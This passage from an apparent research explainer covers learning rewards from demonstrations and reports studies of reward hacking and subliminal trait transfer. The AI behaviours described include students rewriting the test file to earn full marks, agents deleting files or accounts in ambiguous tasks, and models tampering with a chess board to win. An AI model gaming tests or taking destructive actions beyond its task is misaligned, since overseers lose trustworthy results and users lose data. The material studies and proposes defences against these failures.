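For the third task, Damani and colleagues deliberately made cheating possible. The student had to return a Python file that solved a Countdown puzzle and a second file containing the test. It was told to leave the test unchanged, but the training reward came from running whatever test file it returned, so it could earn full marks by rewriting the test. 10% of the demonstrations, which came from OpenAI's o4-mini, showed it how to do this. The researchers used a separate copy of the original test to measure how often the solutions really worked.

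After SFT, reinforcement learning on the flawed reward led the student to cheat more than 96% of the time. Damani and colleagues tried penalties of different strengths for moving away from the SFT model, but none made a real difference. They suggest this is because a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one. With VARL, cheating fell to 1%, and the share of puzzles solved honestly rose from 20% to 60%, almost as high as with a reward that couldn't be gamed.

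Cheating did become more common around the 30th update, then dropped quickly. The formula for an ideal discriminator shows why a drop would be expected. If half of the student's passing answers change the test, compared with 10% of the expert's, a cheating answer gets $0.1/(0.1+0.5) = 0.17$ and an honest one gets $0.9/(0.9+0.5) = 0.64$, almost four times as much.

The same formula can't explain why cheating fell as low as 1%. Once the student cheats in 10% of its answers, as the expert does, both kinds of answer score 0.5 and training stops pushing the student to cheat less. Below 10%, an ideal discriminator would favour cheating, because it would be rarer in the student's answers than in the expert's. The actual discriminator reduced cheating further than an ideal one would have, but a trainer can't rely on that happening again.

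Multiplying the scores was important because adding them can give cheating the higher reward. Suppose a cheating answer passes and has $D = 0.05$, while the student's honest answers have $D = 0.6$ and pass 20% of the time. Adding the scores gives cheating a reward of 1.05 and an honest attempt an average of 0.8. Multiplying them reduces these rewards to 0.05 and 0.12, so honest attempts do better. In the experiments, adding worked about as well as multiplying for bug fixing, where few passing answers were suspicious, but much worse for Countdown.

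All three tasks involved single answers. An agent's cheating can be harder to detect, since the agent might find the accepted patch in the repository's history and submit something that looks exactly like a developer's work. A discriminator given only the patch would score it highly. For Nemotron's software specialist, NVIDIA addressed this by deleting later commits from each repository and blocking commands that could download them again.

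## What faults can demonstrations and learned rewards pass on?

A student can copy its expert's mistakes and pick up habits that none of the demonstrations show. In one experiment, an agent learned from harmless plans written by an expert that had been trained to delete things. It then destroyed a file, account or other resource in 34% of its runs, compared with 6% for the same model without this training. A student trained on a learned reward can also raise its score by exploiting the reward's errors.

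### Experts who make mistakes

Most methods treat whatever the expert does often as good, so inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can make a common mistake nearly universal. Suppose an expert skips the tests before submitting in 80% of its runs, and the reference model is equally likely to run or skip them. The inferred reward for skipping is then $\beta \ln 4$ higher than for testing. A student trained on that reward with the same $\beta$ skips the tests 80% of the time, as a clone would. With half the $\beta$, it skips them 94% of the time.

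*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* describes a way to learn from several imperfect experts. The trainer sets a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far each expert $k$ falls short of the best possible behaviour. The method then rejects any reward $r$ that breaks one of these limits:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under $r$. The rewards that satisfy every limit form the feasible reward set, and adding an expert can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

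Say half of all bugs involve dates and half involve databases. Ann fixes date bugs properly but botches database bugs, and Ben does the reverse. A reward gives 1 for whichever kind of fix it favours in each field and 0 for the other:

| The reward favours | Ann's shortfall | Ben's shortfall | Experts' average lead over an agent that botches everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper fixes in both fields | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
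| What Ann does | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| What Ben does | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Botched fixes in both fields | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

If each expert's limit is 0.5, Ben's limit excludes the reward that favours what Ann does, and Ann's limit excludes the reward that favours what Ben does. Two rewards remain, one that favours proper fixes everywhere and one that favours botched fixes everywhere. The method compares the experts with a baseline that the trainer knows is worse, and picks the reward that gives the experts the largest lead. Ann and Ben together identify the right reward, even though neither is close to ideal.

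The paper's language model experiment has the same structure. Each of five experts knows one arithmetic tool, such as addition, and writes "unknown" in place of any other tool, so four of the five demonstrations are wrong for any tool. A 1.5B-parameter model learned to score lists of tool calls from 2,000 tasks. The test measured how often the model scored a correct list above the same list with one wrong tool. With a standard maximum-likelihood method, it did so 32% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. With the feasible-set method, it did so 64% of the time when learning from one expert and 75% when learning from all five.

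This test favours the method. The baseline wrote "unknown" for every tool, which in effect gave the method an example of a wrong answer. The experiment also only scored answers and didn't train a student on the result. More importantly, the experts made different mistakes. If Ann and Ben both skip the tests, a reward for skipping them satisfies both limits. The trainer also has to choose the limits, usually without knowing how good the experts are.

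### Traits that the demonstrations don't show

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire an expert's trait from data unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes their main experiment, in which an expert prompted to love owls writes sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on the numbers comes to prefer owls too, even when any references to owls have been filtered out.

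A trait slightly changes the probabilities of everything the expert writes. If the student starts from the same weights, learning to reproduce those changes can also move the rest of its behaviour towards the expert's. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* traces the effect mainly to a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations. Removing this direction from the student suppresses the trait, and adding it to the original model produces the trait without fine-tuning.

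The effect is much stronger when the expert and student start out as the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small students on numbers from experts that favoured a particular animal. They compared these students with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model:

| Expert and student | Students likelier than every control to name the animal | Median rise among those students |
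|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all of a model's weights.

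Traits can pass more easily when the student learns from the expert's probabilities. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained experts to give harmful answers on a narrow set of prompts, then used them to train students on harmless material. Here are the shares of students' answers that were coherent but harmful, for an 8B Llama model:

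| Training | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching all the expert's probabilities on its own answers | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The original model's rate was 6.7% and the experts' was 83.3%. In on-policy distillation, the student never trains on text the expert wrote. Askin and colleagues also removed harmful student answers before each update, but this made no real difference.

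Traits can also pass between different models when the data is richer than numbers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to risk harming people to reach a goal and one less willing. Both versions answered ordinary science and reasoning questions, and students with other base models learned from the correct answers. In workplace scenarios where reaching a goal risked harming people, a Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm 31% of the time after learning from the more willing version and 59% after learning from the less willing one. The difference was much smaller for some other pairs of models.

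Cleaning the data only partly helped. The two experts would have chosen different tokens at about 2% of positions. Leaving those positions out of the loss reduced the gap between the Qwen students from 28 to 20 points, and the gap between two Granite students from 23 to 10. The effect remained when another model paraphrased the answers. It also remained after later training on preferences between safe and unsafe answers, although that training made the students more cautious overall.

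### An agent that inherits a habit of deleting

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested subliminal learning in agents. They trained an 8B Llama model on 150 tasks where deletion was the right action, then had it write 400 short plans for harmless tasks, such as generating a report. A filter discarded any plan that contained a word like "delete" or "purge" or named a destructive tool. They then trained the original Llama model on the remaining plans.

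The test tasks were ambiguous, such as dealing with a suspicious file, and never asked for deletion. In the single-turn test the agent only wrote a plan. In the multi-turn test, it had up to eight turns and its tool calls took effect:

| Agent | Destructive first choice, single turn | Destructive first choice, multi-turn | Multi-turn runs ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
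| Student of an expert trained on random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of an expert trained on reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting expert | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The single-turn figure exaggerates the problem because it partly reflects the experts' style. All the experts wrote short plans that committed to one action immediately, and copying that style made even the control students more likely to choose a destructive action. When the agents could investigate first, the control students' first choices were nearly as safe as the original model's, but the deleting expert's student still made destructive first choices far more often.

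Results varied widely between training runs. In the single-turn test, three students trained in the same way chose destructive actions 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of the time. Dang and colleagues also had a language model check the filtered plans for any hint of destruction. It found one such plan among the 1,200, and removing it didn't reduce the average rate of destructive choices.

The filter may have helped to pass on the trait. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting expert's plans, but almost none of the controls' plans. The set of missing tasks could contain information about the expert that nobody would notice by reading the remaining plans one at a time. This can't be the whole explanation, because larger models also passed on the trait when the filter kept most of their plans.

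Since inspecting the data isn't enough, Dang and colleagues recommend testing both the expert and the student on ambiguous tasks. That works only if the tester has some idea of what to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method the trainer can use without knowing what the trait is. The trainer fine-tunes the same base model separately on several datasets from one expert. The trait's contribution to the weight changes is small but nearly identical each time, while the other contributions vary in size, which makes the trait easier to isolate.

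Askin and colleagues also trained misaligned students with an aligned expert, and all three training methods brought the share of harmful answers close to the original model's level.

### Does cheating spread?

A tendency to cheat can pass from expert to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a chess task where the model can beat a strong program only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the board position. They altered an expert's activations so that it always tried to cheat, and had it write number sequences. Students trained on its probabilities for those numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of unaltered experts, or of experts altered at random, did so in at most 7.3%.

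Learning to cheat on one task may also lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. The closest evidence comes from emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. Askin and colleagues cite a model that learned only from insecure code and then endorsed extremist politics and rule by AI. They also cite work on production training in which removing the episodes of cheating didn't remove the misalignment that followed.

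In their own experiments, misbehaviour spread more easily to new subjects than to new kinds of task. For instance, a model trained to give harmful medical advice would tend to give harmful financial advice more readily than it would write harmful summaries. By analogy, an agent that copies an expert's habit of rewriting tests might be most likely to cheat on other coding tasks. But insecure code and bad advice aren't quite cheating, and the experiments used single answers, so they don't establish how far an agent's misbehaviour would spread if its expert's trajectories contained cheating.

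This kind of misalignment seems easy to reverse. Fine-tuning on good answers for almost any single combination of subject and task brought the rate of harmful answers close to zero.

### Would a learned reward leave the trait behind?

Rewards can also pass on an expert's hidden traits, even though the student gets only a score for its own attempts. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and a judge with a hidden preference for one animal scored them. GRPO then trained the student on the scores. In 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, the student's preferences moved reliably towards the judge's animal.

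The effects were small. In one group of six versions, four passed the statistical test, and in those the relative likelihood of two animals' names changed by 4% to 18%, too little to noticeably change which animal the student chose. However, judges that favoured undesirable answers, such as rude ones, did affect students' answers in some cases.

These judges got their preferences directly from a prompt or fine-tuning. To test whether IRL blocks hidden traits, researchers would have to infer a reward from a flawed expert's demonstrations and train a new student on it. None of these studies does this, so the question is untested.

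There is reason to expect at least some transfer, because an ideal discriminator gives the same score as on-policy distillation, which does pass on traits. A real discriminator is less precise and may miss such faint signals, especially if it sees only part of the output. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. Using a different family might be a useful precaution, but GAD's discriminator starts as a copy of the student, and RARO uses one model for both roles.

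### When the score rises and success falls

A learned reward is reliable only for behaviour similar to what it was trained on. If a reward model overrates one bad action in a hundred, a student that searches for high scores will tend to find that action.

In ALFWorld, Choudhury tested AgentPRM, which learns a process reward from the results of the student's practice runs. With a reward model trained on 10,000 runs, the student's success rate began to fall after 400 updates, from 82% to 70%, while its process reward kept rising.

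Choudhury gives two possible causes. The student's behaviour may have moved too far from the runs used to train the reward model, or there may have been too few of those runs. Retraining the reward model on the new student's runs helps with the first problem, and it let success keep rising over three rounds. More data helps with the second. In another experiment with 10,000 runs, success fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. Training became much more stable when the reward also included an estimate based on 70,000 runs by a moderately good agent. The student then reached 82% success, compared with 65% for that agent.

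Choudhury trained several reward models on different parts of the data, but all their scores kept rising, so the ensemble gave no warning. Several reward models should give different scores to unfamiliar behaviour, but these had all learned from runs by the same student and presumably shared the same errors. Only the real success rate gave a dependable warning.

AgentPRM's reward came from real outcomes, but a reward inferred from demonstrations does not, and the trainer may have no success rate to check it against. Even a small set of tasks with known results, kept out of training, would therefore be valuable.

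### What a changing discriminator can catch

A discriminator that keeps training is harder to exploit than a fixed reward. For example, a student might start adding a comment to its patches that falsely reports that all the tests pass. This might raise its score at first, but once the comment is more common in the student's patches than in the expert's, the discriminator learns to give patches that contain it lower scores. One student trained against a fixed judge ended up writing almost exclusively about oysters because the judge couldn't adapt in this way.

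The student can start using the trick again if the discriminator stops detecting it. Continuing to train the discriminator on examples from earlier versions of the student, as InversePRM does, helps prevent this.

An ideal discriminator discourages a fault only when the fault is less common in the expert's work than in the student's. Suppose the same false comment appears in 60% of the expert's patches and 50% of the student's. An ideal discriminator then scores patches with the comment $0.6/(0.6+0.5) = 0.55$ and patches without it $0.4/(0.4+0.5) = 0.44$, so the student learns to write the comment more often. VARL's student did end up cheating less than its expert, but an ideal discriminator wouldn't have caused that. A discriminator also can't penalise anything missing from its input, such as the deletion of a backup when the input is only the final patch.

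The changing standard also makes progress harder to measure. The same patch can score 0.8 one day and 0.5 a week later because the discriminator has improved, so a flat reward curve could mean that the agent is improving steadily or not at all.

### Can an inferred reward show what a model is pursuing?

IRL can also be used to audit a finished model. The auditor treats the model as the expert and infers a reward from its outputs. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applied this method to models with 70 million and 410 million parameters that had been trained to be less toxic. The inferred rewards agreed closely with human judgements of toxicity.

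That is encouraging, but the auditors already knew what the models had been trained to do. Finding an objective nobody expected is harder, and a serious obstacle is that many rewards provably fit the same behaviour.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) handles this by inferring a probability distribution over possible rewards. The distribution narrows as evidence arrives, and its remaining width shows how uncertain the auditor should be. The method also flags prompts on which the inferred reward can't be trusted. Training a model with the refined reward reduced toxicity about as much as training with the true reward. *IR³* (2026) searches inside the inferred reward model for features linked to reward hacking, so that a developer could target them for repair. It also notes that this kind of auditing has been rare.

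A narrow distribution can still mislead, because it covers only the kinds of reward the auditor has allowed for. More evidence helps only if it includes situations in which the candidate rewards lead to different behaviour. The student with the deletion habit usually obeyed when a task explicitly ruled out deletion, and it did about as well as the original model on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. An auditor using only those tasks could have inferred much the same reward for both models. The models differed on ambiguous tasks, which an auditor would have to think of including.
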